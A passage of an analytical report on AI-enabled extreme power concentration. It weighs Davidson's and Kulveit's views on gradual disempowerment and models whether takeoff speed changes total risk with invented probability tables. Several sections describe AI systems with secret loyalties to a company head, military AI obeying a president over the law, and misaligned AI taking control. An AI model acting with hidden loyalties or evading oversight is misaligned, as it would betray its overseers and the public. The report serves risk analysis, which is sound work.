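Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with no humans in control, not even the rich and powerful. Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with their paper. He mainly argues that convincing accounts of the process either depend on misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their developers or users don't want, or end with power concentrated among humans.

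His economic argument is that if neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money on their behalf. Even if AI systems were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them. Most people would lose out because they own little capital, but humanity as a whole would not.

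Davidson makes a similar point about politics. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he puts the number of people who control them in the dozens. These people would have truthful, extremely capable AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson accepts that states could stop serving citizens whose work had no value, which he thinks would leave power with "a relatively small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials". He guesses that, if the alignment problem is solved, every human losing power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

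Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what humanity would want after full reflection, he agrees with Davidson. If it means only that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks everyone could still lose power. AI systems in a ministry would probably serve the ministry, and large institutions often control their leaders more than their leaders control them. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the money is used.

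He also doubted that owning wealth would let people control culture, because culture shapes what the wealthy want. His example was anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, which influence American political debate and even Elon Musk, who has more than ten million times their owners' wealth. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture, and asked why officials wouldn't notice they were losing control and change the systems' goals. Someone else in the discussion objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew about those executions.

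Another co-author of the paper suggested that elites might give up power even if they understood what was happening. A ruler might accept a deal that brought a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI would take over. Once some people accepted such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders who wanted to stop this together would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

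Davidson's argument is stronger for the early stages. As long as AI systems obey someone, the people who give the instructions keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. Kulveit and his co-authors are more convincing about the very long run, because people who are formally in control can lose actual control over generations. Neither side has much evidence about how long the early stages would last.

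Their disagreement affects whether slowing AI down would reduce the risk of concentrated power. The argument that a slower takeoff merely replaces sudden seizures of power with gradual concentration only works if gradual change leaves a small group of humans in charge, as Davidson thinks it would. If all humans lost power, slowing AI down might still be a mistake, but it would have replaced the risk of concentrated power with a different danger. Suppose a slower takeoff made it 10 percentage points more likely that most people would lose their leverage. If outcomes where a few humans stayed in charge made up only 3 of those points, the risk of concentrated power would rise by 3 points.

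Davidson's criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* supplies something the substitution argument needs, although he doesn't make that argument and thinks coups would concentrate power further. His notes also say that the gradual process would not be just another kind of power grab, because elites could leave markets and cultural change alone. To meet Hadshar's definition, the people left in charge would still have to be few enough, and free enough from one another's control. Fifty thousand shareholders who still competed, sued each other and voted governments out would form a very unequal society, but no small group among them would make all the important decisions.

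Kulveit's reply still allows for concentrated power in one case. If a government's AI systems served the president personally rather than the state, the president would become a dictator. Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to resist this, but if the country dominated the rest of the world, such a dictatorship would clearly be an extreme concentration of power.

### Taxes and shared ownership

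The most practical objection is that governments could share the income from AI. Trammell and Patel think a global, steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare how much control citizens would have under each of the main ways of distributing the proceeds.

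| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash payments | Their vote, which influences how the state taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | The same, plus the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them | Their own votes as shareholders |
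| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Their own machines or buildings | The ability to redirect them, shut them down or even destroy them |

The last proposal sounds absurd, and Trammell and Ho admit that it would be very risky if done badly. They include it because, unlike the other proposals, it would replace workers' power to stop production by going on strike. A citizen with a switch could stop a machine, which someone who receives only a monthly payment could not do.

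Trammell and Ho also give a good reason not to be fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly but also disabled people. Rich people pay taxes partly because other taxpayers support a legal system that punishes tax evasion. That arrangement could continue after most people stopped working.

Pensions show that a state can support people who don't produce anything. They are weaker evidence that a state would support a whole population that produced nothing, if machines had replaced its soldiers and officials as well as its workers. Countries that pay pensions today still need most of their citizens. Pensioners also have children who work, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves.

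Davidson suggested that the state could tax AI and give everyone a one-time payment, which they would have to invest, spending only the returns. People would then have their own income and depend less on each year's budget. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson said this was already true, and asked why the end of wages would make it matter more. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a person who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

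Competition between countries makes the problem harder. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens might fall behind others that didn't, and owners could move their assets to wherever taxes were lowest. This is one reason to want a global tax, but that would require many governments to cooperate at a time when each had less need of its own people. Voting shares that people already held would be harder to take away than a payment the government had to renew every year. The best time to hand out those shares would be while the government still needed its people.

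## The view that the routes offset each other and total risk barely changes

A slow takeoff makes it harder for one project to get far enough ahead to seize power. It also gives employers, armies and ministries more time to stop needing people. Anyone who accepts both points may suspect that takeoff speed affects how power becomes concentrated but has little effect on whether it does.

This suspicion assumes that a slower takeoff lowers the risk of a seizure of power, raises the risk from the gradual route, and does both by about the same amount. If so, the total risk of extreme power concentration would be almost the same at any speed. These assumptions are only about probability, so they leave open whether the two kinds of outcome would be equally bad.

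### Who holds which part

No one seems to have published all three claims together. The claim about seizures of power is common. Kokotajlo sketched a version of it in 2019 before arguing against it, and noted that its supporters often cite Paul Christiano. In this version, AI progress spreads among many projects through trade and theft. Some rival is always close behind, and the weaker projects can join forces against the leader.

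Kokotajlo replied that he thought a great power thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If AI repeats that period at ten to a hundred times the speed, he reasoned, a lead of between three years and about four months might be enough. He later withdrew the argument, but it would be hard to rule out completely a seizure of power in a slow takeoff.

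The claim that slower progress raises gradual risk has less support than it might seem. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that some dangers would play a larger role in a slow takeoff, but a danger can play a larger role without growing if other dangers shrink. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of seizure fell from 20% to 4% while gradual risk stayed at 6%. The gradual route's share of the total would rise from 23% to 60%, even though total risk would fall from 26% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI abilities, which is different from arguing that slow progress makes this more likely.

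No one seems to have argued in print that the two changes are about equal, and some recommendations conflict with that claim. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer slow, cooperative development, partly because a race to superintelligence threatens to concentrate power. If slower progress left the total risk of concentrated power about the same, that reason would disappear, but their other reasons, war between great powers and loss of control over the AI itself, would remain.

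The closest published argument concerns government oversight rather than the speed of AI progress. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar warns that stricter oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. Applying the same idea to takeoff speed is this report's own extension, and total risk would stay about the same only if slower progress raised the risk from some routes about as much as it lowered the risk from others.

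### When the total stays flat

Let q be the chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within some set time, such as two years. Any longer takeoff counts as slow.

total risk = q × P(concentration if fast) + (1 − q) × P(concentration if slow)

The total risk is an average of the risks under each kind of takeoff, weighted by how likely each kind is. If q rises by 10 percentage points, the total changes by a tenth of the difference between the two risks. If the two risks are equal, q has no effect, so someone could be badly wrong about takeoff speed and still estimate the total correctly.

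Both routes contribute to each of these risks, but each case should be counted under only one. Otherwise a company that first replaced most workers and then used a decisive lead to take control would be counted twice. A simple rule is to count a case as a seizure whenever someone used a decisive lead to take control, even if years of automation came first. Sudden coups without a decisive lead fit neither route, so a complete table would need a third row for them, but the invented figures below leave them out.

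| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 20% | 4% |
| Gradual | 2% | 18% |
| Total | 22% | 22% |

If the probability of a fast takeoff, q, is 10%, seizure contributes 5.6 percentage points to the total risk (a tenth of 20% plus nine-tenths of 4%) and the gradual route contributes 16.4. If q is 90%, seizure contributes 18.4 points and the gradual route 3.6. The total is 22% in both cases, but seizure's share of it rises from about a quarter to more than four-fifths.

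This balance is easy to upset. If gradual risk in a slow takeoff were 8% instead of 18%, the total risk in a slow takeoff would be only 12%. The overall total would then rise from 13% when q is 10% to 21% when q is 90%. A single number, the offset share, captures the difference between the two examples:

offset share = rise in gradual risk / fall in seizure risk

From the fast column to the slow one, seizure risk in the original table falls by 16 points and gradual risk rises by 16, so the offset share is 1. In the altered version, gradual risk rises by only 6 points, so the offset share is 6/16, or 0.375. The rise in gradual risk then cancels a little over a third of the fall in seizure risk.

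| Gradual risk if slow | Offset share | Total when q is 10% | Total when q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.06 | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| 8% | 0.375 | 13% | 21% |
| 18% | 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 26% | 1.5 | 29.2% | 22.8% |

The share can exceed 1, in which case slower progress makes concentration more likely overall. It can also be negative, if slower progress lowers the risk from both routes.

There is no obvious reason for the share to stay at 1. Seizure risk depends on factors like how quickly software can improve and how well companies guard it. Gradual risk depends on who pays taxes, who commands the army and who owns the machines. Unless something connected the two changes, it would be a coincidence if they cancelled out.

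However, speed can have a weak effect even if the offset is only partial. With gradual risk at 8%, making a fast takeoff 10 points less likely lowers the total by one percentage point. Whatever the offset share, a modest change in the odds of a fast takeoff can change the total only modestly.

The formula also assumes that q can change while the four risks in the table stay the same. That is reasonable when someone learns that takeoff will probably be slow, but less so when a government makes it slow. If the government did this by merging all AI projects into one, the risk of seizure in a slow takeoff might be well above 4%, because whoever estimated 4% was probably imagining many competing projects.

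### Two ways for one route to replace another

One route can replace another passively or actively. In passive substitution, preventing a seizure only leaves the gradual route open. In active substitution, the slower progress that prevents the seizure also makes gradual concentration more likely. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases people who would have lost power suddenly lose it slowly instead.

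Passive substitution offsets very little of the benefit of preventing a seizure unless gradual concentration is already likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a seizure and a 10% chance of gradual concentration, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. Removing the risk of seizure completely leaves 10%, so the total falls by 18 points rather than 20. The 2-point difference is the chance that both would have happened, with the seizure coming first. In those cases, power still becomes concentrated gradually when the seizure is prevented.

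If we count each case under only one route, with seizure taking priority, gradual risk rises from 8% to 10%. Gradual concentration hasn't become more likely, since the extra 2 points are cases that were previously counted as seizures. The offset share is the 2-point rise in gradual risk divided by the 20-point fall in seizure risk, or 0.1, which is also the chance of gradual concentration when nobody seizes power. These two numbers are always equal in passive substitution, so it can cancel most of the benefit only if that chance is close to 1.

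If that chance were 90%, removing the risk of seizure would lower the total only from 92% to 90%. The total barely changes only because power becomes concentrated in nearly every case. 80,000 Hours says that the forces pushing towards concentration might be too strong to stop, but that extreme concentration doesn't seem inevitable.

Medicine has the same problem. A patient who survives a heart attack can still die of cancer, and statisticians call these competing risks. A cure for heart disease would not change anyone's chance of dying eventually, which is 100%. But it would lower their chance of dying in the next ten years, because most people would not die of another illness in that time.

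Active substitution requires a reason why slow progress itself would help power to concentrate. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post about AI catastrophes in general, gives one that also applies to power. If AI improves gradually and nothing terrible happens, people may start to dismiss warnings as alarmist, and a society that depends on AI is unlikely to give it up.

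The post contrasts this with dangers that have a clear threshold. Before the first atomic test, physicists checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. When a danger grows in small steps, researchers are less likely to stop and evaluate each one. Similarly, if an army replaces its soldiers one unit at a time, no single replacement may seem like the moment to object. The post still argues that slow takeoff is safer overall, partly because engineers are more likely to catch a problem when each step is small, and partly because outsiders have time to intervene.

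The invented table depends heavily on active substitution. In its slow column, gradual concentration happens in 18% of all cases, or 18.75% of the cases without a seizure. If only passive substitution occurred, the same 18.75% rate would apply to the 80% of fast takeoffs without a seizure. Gradual concentration would then happen in 15% of fast takeoffs instead of 2%, bringing their total risk to 35%. Slower progress would lower that total by 13 points, to 22%.

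So total risk stays flat only if a fast takeoff prevents most of the gradual concentration that would otherwise occur even when nobody seizes power. This is the hardest part of the thesis to defend, because a fast takeoff would also make workers and soldiers unnecessary, and sooner. Hadshar's fictional scenario, in which executives gain control gradually after an intelligence explosion, falls in the cell given 2% in the table. 80,000 Hours also says speed could help a small group, because elections might come too rarely to have much influence and people without the best AI might be unable to keep up with events.

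The cell could still be small. In an interview reproduced in *The Cognitive Revolution's What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson said he expected the world to pass through a dangerous period and come out of it. If AI systems throughout the economy, government and military are built to follow the law and maintain a balance of power, they might make later coups almost impossible. A fast takeoff could bring that protection early, before people had slowly lost their leverage. But Davidson was talking about coups, and the protection depends on someone installing the right AI systems in time. He also said that much of his worry came from fast progress combined with weak limits on companies and the president.

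A fast takeoff might more often end with misaligned AI in control. The risk of concentrated human power would then be lower, because no small group of people would be in charge. The total would look similar for fast and slow progress only because it left out the disaster of AI takeover.

The answer also depends on where the comparison ends. By 2040, say, a slow takeoff might not have gone far enough to make most people unnecessary, so both risks could be lower than in a fast one. Without a deadline, the gradual route has unlimited time in every case where nobody seizes power, including the fast takeoffs. Active substitution is most plausible if the comparison ends at a stage of AI development instead of a date. When AI first becomes able to do nearly every job, people may still have unions, savings and a human army after a two-year takeoff, but might have lost all three after a thirty-year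 one. The people in the fast takeoff would have to use that leverage quickly, though, before it disappeared.

### Risk between the extremes

Comparing only a fast takeoff with a slow one can hide differences in total risk at speeds in between. If the risk were 22% for both a one-year and a thirty-year takeoff, it could still be much higher or lower for a five-year takeoff.

Total risk might be higher. Five years could be long enough for governments to automate much of the army and civil service, but short enough for one company to finish with a decisive lead. The company would then face a population that had already lost its ability to resist. Seizure risk might be 16% and gradual risk 14%, for a total of 30%. 80,000 Hours expects the mechanisms it describes to reinforce one another in this way. For example, concentrated wealth can buy the political influence needed for a power grab, and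 a public that doesn't understand what is happening is easier to exploit.

Total risk might also be lower at an intermediate speed. If takeoff lasted five years, rivals might keep up with the leader, and change might still be quick enough for voters to notice it and act before employers and generals stopped needing them. Seizure risk might be 7% and gradual risk 5%, for a total of 12%. Stretching a one-year takeoff to five years would then nearly halve the risk, and stretching it to thirty would undo the gain. Someone who compared only the one-year and thirty-year takeoffs would conclude that speed made no difference.

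Any estimate for "slow takeoff" has the same problem, because the label covers a wide range of speeds. Two forecasters could agree about the risk at every speed and still give different estimates if one thought a slow takeoff would most likely take five years and the other thirty. The middle of the range also matters in practice, because it includes the three or four years that Davidson's 2023 forecasts add up to.

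### What published estimates can fill in

Davidson has given one of the few public probability estimates for this kind of risk. In the interview reproduced by The Cognitive Revolution, he guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years. He put the risk from existing political trends alone, ignoring AI, at around 2%.

A total like this cannot show whether speed matters. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. If the risk is 18% in a fast takeoff and 2% in a slow one, the total is 10%, even though a fast takeoff is nine times as risky. The total is also 10% if the risk is 10% in both, in which case speed makes no difference.

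The 10% figure also covers coups in a single country and leaves out futures in which a few people end up in charge without a coup, so it doesn't measure extreme power concentration. Much of the risk Davidson described doesn't require a decisive lead over rival AI projects. The case he called simplest, a president with a personally loyal robot army, would go in the missing third row.

When asked about the next five years instead of thirty, Davidson said he saw a risk only because automated AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. So he attributes nearly all of the near-term risk to fast takeoffs. Over thirty years, slow progress would still carry some risk in his view, because he thinks AI much weaker than superintelligence could make surveillance easier and speed up the decline of democratic institutions. He didn't estimate how large that risk was.

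Other surveys cover a different kind of concentration. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gathered between April and June 2026. Of the respondents, 46% expected that only two or three actors could build the most advanced models in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups could. Few chose a position near the middle.

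The split varied by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group. The share of people who expect an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Capability could also be spread over dozens of dictatorships, or stay with three companies that elected governments kept under control. Brandt and Segal asked respondents which events would change their forecasts, including a war between the United States and China and the nationalisation of a leading AI company, but the results they report don't include answers for a fast takeoff and a slow one.

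### Forecasts that depend on speed

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary with the same title, the sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

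Their answers are some evidence against active substitution, because faster progress doesn't leave ordinary people with a larger share in any of the following forecasts. The median economist expected workers to receive 52% of economic output in 2050 if AI progress was slow, 50% if it was moderate and 45% if it was rapid. The richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. Economists expected that share to reach 80% in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with 75% when they made no assumption about AI. Superforecasters expected a much smaller difference, with 75% after rapid progress and 74.5% with no assumption about AI.

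That is weak evidence against the thesis. The richest tenth of American households includes millions of people, so a difference of a few points for them is little help in judging whether a handful of people could rule unchecked. The scenarios also describe how far AI gets by 2030, which isn't the same as takeoff speed. By any given date, AI will have replaced fewer workers in a slow takeoff than in a fast one that began at the same time. The active version of the thesis is more convincing when slow and fast takeoffs are compared at the same stage of AI development, but these forecasts compare scenarios at the same date.

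Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts and calculated how much of the spread came from differences between scenarios for the pace of AI progress. For wealth inequality, these differences accounted for 6.1% of the spread in forecasts for 2030 and 1.9% for 2050. Knowing whether progress would be rapid would therefore leave nearly all of the uncertainty about wealth inequality in place.

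If the same were true of extreme power concentration, total risk could stay nearly the same at different speeds even if the routes didn't offset each other. Speed might matter less than laws, institutions and who is in office. But the percentages are low partly because economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, and because the calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios. A rare scenario can be far more dangerous than the others and still account for little of the overall spread.

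A smaller pilot study shows how to ask conditional questions about a sudden acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

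The participants then answered again, assuming various things had happened. If AI systems were beating human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. Assuming high scores on a set of day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. Questions like these can therefore show which evidence would bring people closer to agreement. The probabilities are dated, because the pilot took place before AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

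The participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as worldwide energy use doubling or halving within a year, or an increase in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap between them.

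This would be a serious problem for anyone measuring how speed affects power, because the formula depends on the difference between two risks, not their ratio. If a fast takeoff doubled everyone's estimate, someone who started at 18% would add 18 percentage points and someone who started at 0.5% would add half a point. They would disagree completely about whether total risk barely changes, even though they agree that speed doubles this risk.

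### Questions that nobody seems to have asked

None of these studies covered extreme power concentration. Filling in the table would take at least five estimates from each person: one for the chance of a fast takeoff and one for each of the four combinations of route and speed. Including coups without a decisive lead would take two more. Each person would also need to give estimates for at least one intermediate speed to show whether risk is highest or lowest somewhere between the extremes.

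Someone would have to decide whether each outcome had occurred, and Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration is hard to apply from outside. A panel of experts could vote on it, but votes are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* announced a forecasting panel whose members were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. Readers took this for the probability of rapid progress until a commenter objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report. The average is not an estimate of q, because panelists who were certain that 23% of the panel would vote for "rapid" would give the same answer, even though they thought a majority for it was impossible.

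The answers would also have to fit together. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, a 30% risk if it is fast and a 10% risk if it is slow has to put the total risk at 20%. People often fail such checks. Karger and colleagues discarded between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the economists' overall forecasts didn't fit their forecasts for the separate scenarios. The curves the researchers fitted to the answers may have caused some of the mismatches.

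Even consistent answers might not show what would happen if someone slowed AI down. Karger and colleagues caution that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between two forecasts is not purely an effect of AI. A survey about power would therefore have to specify why takeoff was slow. A forecaster could reasonably give different answers depending on whether chips were scarce, governments had slowed AI by treaty, or a single company had bought its rivals and then slowed down.

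## The view that takeoff speed still changes the total

In the invented table, the total stays flat at 22% and the two routes are alternatives. Critics could object that one route often leads to the other, and that some dangerous coups fit neither. They could also point to conditions that would lower both risks, or argue that rule by one dictator is worse than rule by a few hundred rich families, even if both are equally likely.

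Several researchers have published the claims behind these objections, though nobody seems to have aimed them at the flat total itself.

### When one route leads to the other

In the profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes three forces that could concentrate power: power grabs, wealth, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. She thinks wealth and public confusion make a power grab easier, and that whoever takes over a leading company or government can then more easily make money and control information. In the interview, she said she was most worried about combinations of these forces, perhaps with several power grabs in different organisations at different times.

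Her fictional scenario includes most of the steps by which gradual capture could prepare for a seizure of power. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The government council's economic models, which run on that company's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens who ask their AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

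Hadshar's executives never need to seize control openly. But if a new president threatened to break up the company in 2035 and the executives decided to seize control, they would need a much smaller technical advantage than in 2029, because the treasury, the army's suppliers and the news would all rely on the company. A six-month lead that might have been only a commercial advantage in 2029 could be enough to take over in 2035. The slow loss of leverage would then have made a seizure more likely instead of substituting for it.

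Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that many power grabs might come at the end of a long and messy process. The group that seized power might be a new mixture of people and AI, which today's protections against coups were not designed to stop.

A quick seizure of power can also come first, with most of the concentration following over the next few years. For example, the head of an AI company might use a decisive lead to take over the United States in a week. At first the new ruler would depend on the generals, officials and engineers who supported the coup, and could fall if they changed sides. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues warn that such a ruler could later replace all of them, including the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Abroad, the ruler could stop other countries from developing powerful AI, or keep the American economy growing faster than theirs until it was far larger.

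The invented table would count both cases as seizures, since someone used a decisive lead to take control, so it doesn't show how much the gradual changes contributed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slower progress cuts the chance that anyone gains a decisive lead from 50% to 20%. If only 40% of leaders with such a lead take control, because staff and officials often refuse to help, seizure risk falls from 20% to 8%. But slower progress also gives organisations time to replace the people who might refuse. If 70% of leaders then succeed, seizure risk falls only to 14%. Slower progress still makes seizures less likely, but by 6 percentage points instead of 12.

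Someone who thinks the total risk stays the same at any speed can accept all of this. If seizure risk falls by 6 points instead of 12, gradual risk has to rise by only 6 points to cancel the fall, so compounding could make it easier for the total to stay the same. Compounding is a good reason not to treat the routes as alternatives, but it doesn't show whether faster or slower progress is more dangerous.

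Compounding also takes time. Hadshar thinks that in a fast takeoff, nobody could gain much power by gradually shaping what people know and believe. In a very slow takeoff, there would be plenty of time for that, but perhaps nobody would have a decisive lead. This is one reason to suspect the risk is highest at some speed in between.

### Coups that depend on deployment

Slow takeoffs could also end in sudden coups. Besides the danger of exclusive access, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader or secretly loyal to someone else. Both of these dangers depend on impact takeoff, because they arise only once governments and armies use advanced AI widely.

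In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explains how open loyalty could lead to a coup. In his scenario, tension with China is rising and the United States is rushing to automate its armed forces. The president argues that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough political power to overrule them. Once the machines are in place, the president can ignore the courts and send drones to clear protesters. Davidson expects such a president to use as little force as possible, to keep looking legitimate.

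This plan doesn't require brilliant strategic advice from AI, because the strategy is obvious. The same outcome may not even require a plan. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The omission matters only when the head of state gives an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP he wasn't confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would forbid an army of robots loyal to the president, although he thinks such an army would clearly violate the Constitution's spirit.

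The plotters would not need the whole army either. Coups often succeed because everyone else believes they have already succeeded. 80,000 Hours cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, with 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana with only 10. Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

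A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the ministry or army that bought it while advancing someone else's interests. The head of an AI company would have more use for this than a president, who can often demand loyalty openly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to escape all three. The paper mentions a leading model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is far from a coup, but similar behavior in an AI system advising a ministry could influence policy.

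Davidson thinks secret loyalties would be technically much harder to use. Someone might keep a copy of the system and expose the plot years later with a better test. Armies also use many systems from many suppliers, and they already look for foreign spies. A company would have to keep control of much of this equipment without any reviewer noticing. A big technical lead would make this easier, so secret loyalties are most dangerous when one company is far ahead and the army uses its products anyway.

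Company heads or presidents might take over an automated army, and Forethought points out that a foreign enemy could also do so by hacking it. A successful hack could give the attacker control of the weapons, whereas a conventional attack only destroys them.

Hadshar worries that armies are often slow to adopt new technology, even though that might seem to make all this unlikely. An army that distrusts new technology may have little experience of checking it, and may then adopt it in a hurry when a rival appears to be ahead. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. She would be more comfortable with a steady, medium pace, but she cares most about how carefully armies deploy AI. When 80,000 Hours published its profile in 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop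 by 2030.

These coups don't require a decisive lead, so they belong in the row the invented table left out. Adding that row could change the comparison in either direction.

| Assumption about coups without a decisive lead | Risk of such a coup if fast | Risk of such a coup if slow | Total if fast | Total if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed makes no difference | 5% | 5% | 27% | 27% |
| Slow takeoffs give leaders more time to deploy loyal AI | 3% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
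| Fast takeoffs lead to careless deployment | 8% | 3% | 30% | 25% |

The best reply for a defender of the thesis is that speed makes no difference to these coups, so they add the same amount to the total risk at any speed. Davidson's view of autocracies gives this reply some support. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of this kind of takeover in the long run, because their leaders already hold much of the power they would need. In such countries, speed might affect when a takeover happens more than whether it happens. In a democracy with independent courts and a law-abiding army, the risk would depend more on whether anyone had time to check the AI systems before the army relied on them.

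The figures in the new row should probably be small in any case. Widespread deployment makes coups easier, but it doesn't by itself give the winner control over foreign powers that have their own automated armies.

### Conditions that lower both risks

Power might also stay widely distributed however fast AI progresses. One reason, which Hadshar gives in an article for 80,000 Hours, is that AI may never become very good at the skills that matter most for power, such as persuasion or AI research. If its abilities levelled off at a low enough level, nobody would gain a decisive lead, and employers and armies would still need many people. Recent progress in persuasion and coding makes a very low limit less likely, but abilities could still level off before AI can run a ministry or an army without human help.

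Alternatively, AI research might speed up only a little when AI does the work, so the leader's rivals could catch up. That would mainly reduce the risk of a seizure of power, because ordinary progress could still replace workers and soldiers over twenty or thirty years.

Greater competition would have a similarly uneven effect. 80,000 Hours suggests that progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power that systems use while they run, which could allow more companies to compete. Consumers might then get AI nearly as good as what the leading companies use themselves, which would make it harder for anyone to pull far ahead. But citizens with excellent AI advisers could still lose the leverage they get from working and paying taxes.

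Strong institutions are a better example of something that would lower both risks. A court that could stop a president from buying personally loyal drones could also enforce a tax on the owners of AI companies. Hadshar notes that voters, journalists, civil society and most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they have good reason to defend the present system.

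Hadshar doubts that this shared interest will be enough. When her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked why people would allow something almost nobody wants, she answered that war, unemployment and arguments about the rights of AI systems could take up most of people's attention. The beginning of something worse might also be hard to tell from ordinary corruption. And if owning even a little capital made people rich, many might accept the money and not worry about their children's political rights. But she thinks people would fight hard to stop it if the danger were obvious and nothing else seemed more urgent.

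AI could also strengthen institutions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is mainly about how smaller wars could lead to a loss of control over AI, but it also says that AI's effect on government depends on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them. An auditor who can use AI to check every military contract is better placed to stop a corrupt one, but a ministry that replaces the auditor with AI loses someone who could refuse to sign, even if it checks just as many contracts.

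Another argument, from 80,000 Hours, is that fear of misaligned AI would slow its use and deter people from attempting a power grab with systems that might turn on them. Davidson agrees that a president who knew AI was untrustworthy would be foolish to give it control of an army, but says that one who wrongly trusted it might go ahead with a coup and later lose power to the AI.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the heads of AI companies have comfortable lives and would not want to take even a one-in-twenty chance of causing an AI takeover. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell a system had already accepted most of that risk. But he conceded that a company planning a coup would probably have to push its AI into the army faster than its rivals, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this.

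Unreliable AI is therefore a poor safeguard, because it deters only those who recognise the problem.

A condition that lowered both risks would not necessarily make speed matter. If better institutions halved every figure in the original table, the total would be 11% in both fast and slow takeoffs. This is consistent with the thesis that speed has little effect on the total. A flat total therefore doesn't imply that nothing can reduce the risk.

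Speed and risk can also be linked because they share a cause, in which case takeoff speed could help predict the risk even if changing it did no good. Suppose half of slow takeoffs are slow because AI reaches a low ceiling, and the risk in those cases is 4%. The other half are slow because of chip shortages or treaties, and the risk is 22%, the same as in fast takeoffs. The average for slow takeoffs is then 13%, so someone who learned only that takeoff would be slow should feel considerably safer. But a government that slowed AI by treaty would leave the risk at 22% in this example, because a treaty can't lower the ceiling on what AI can do.

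### Equal odds, unequal harm

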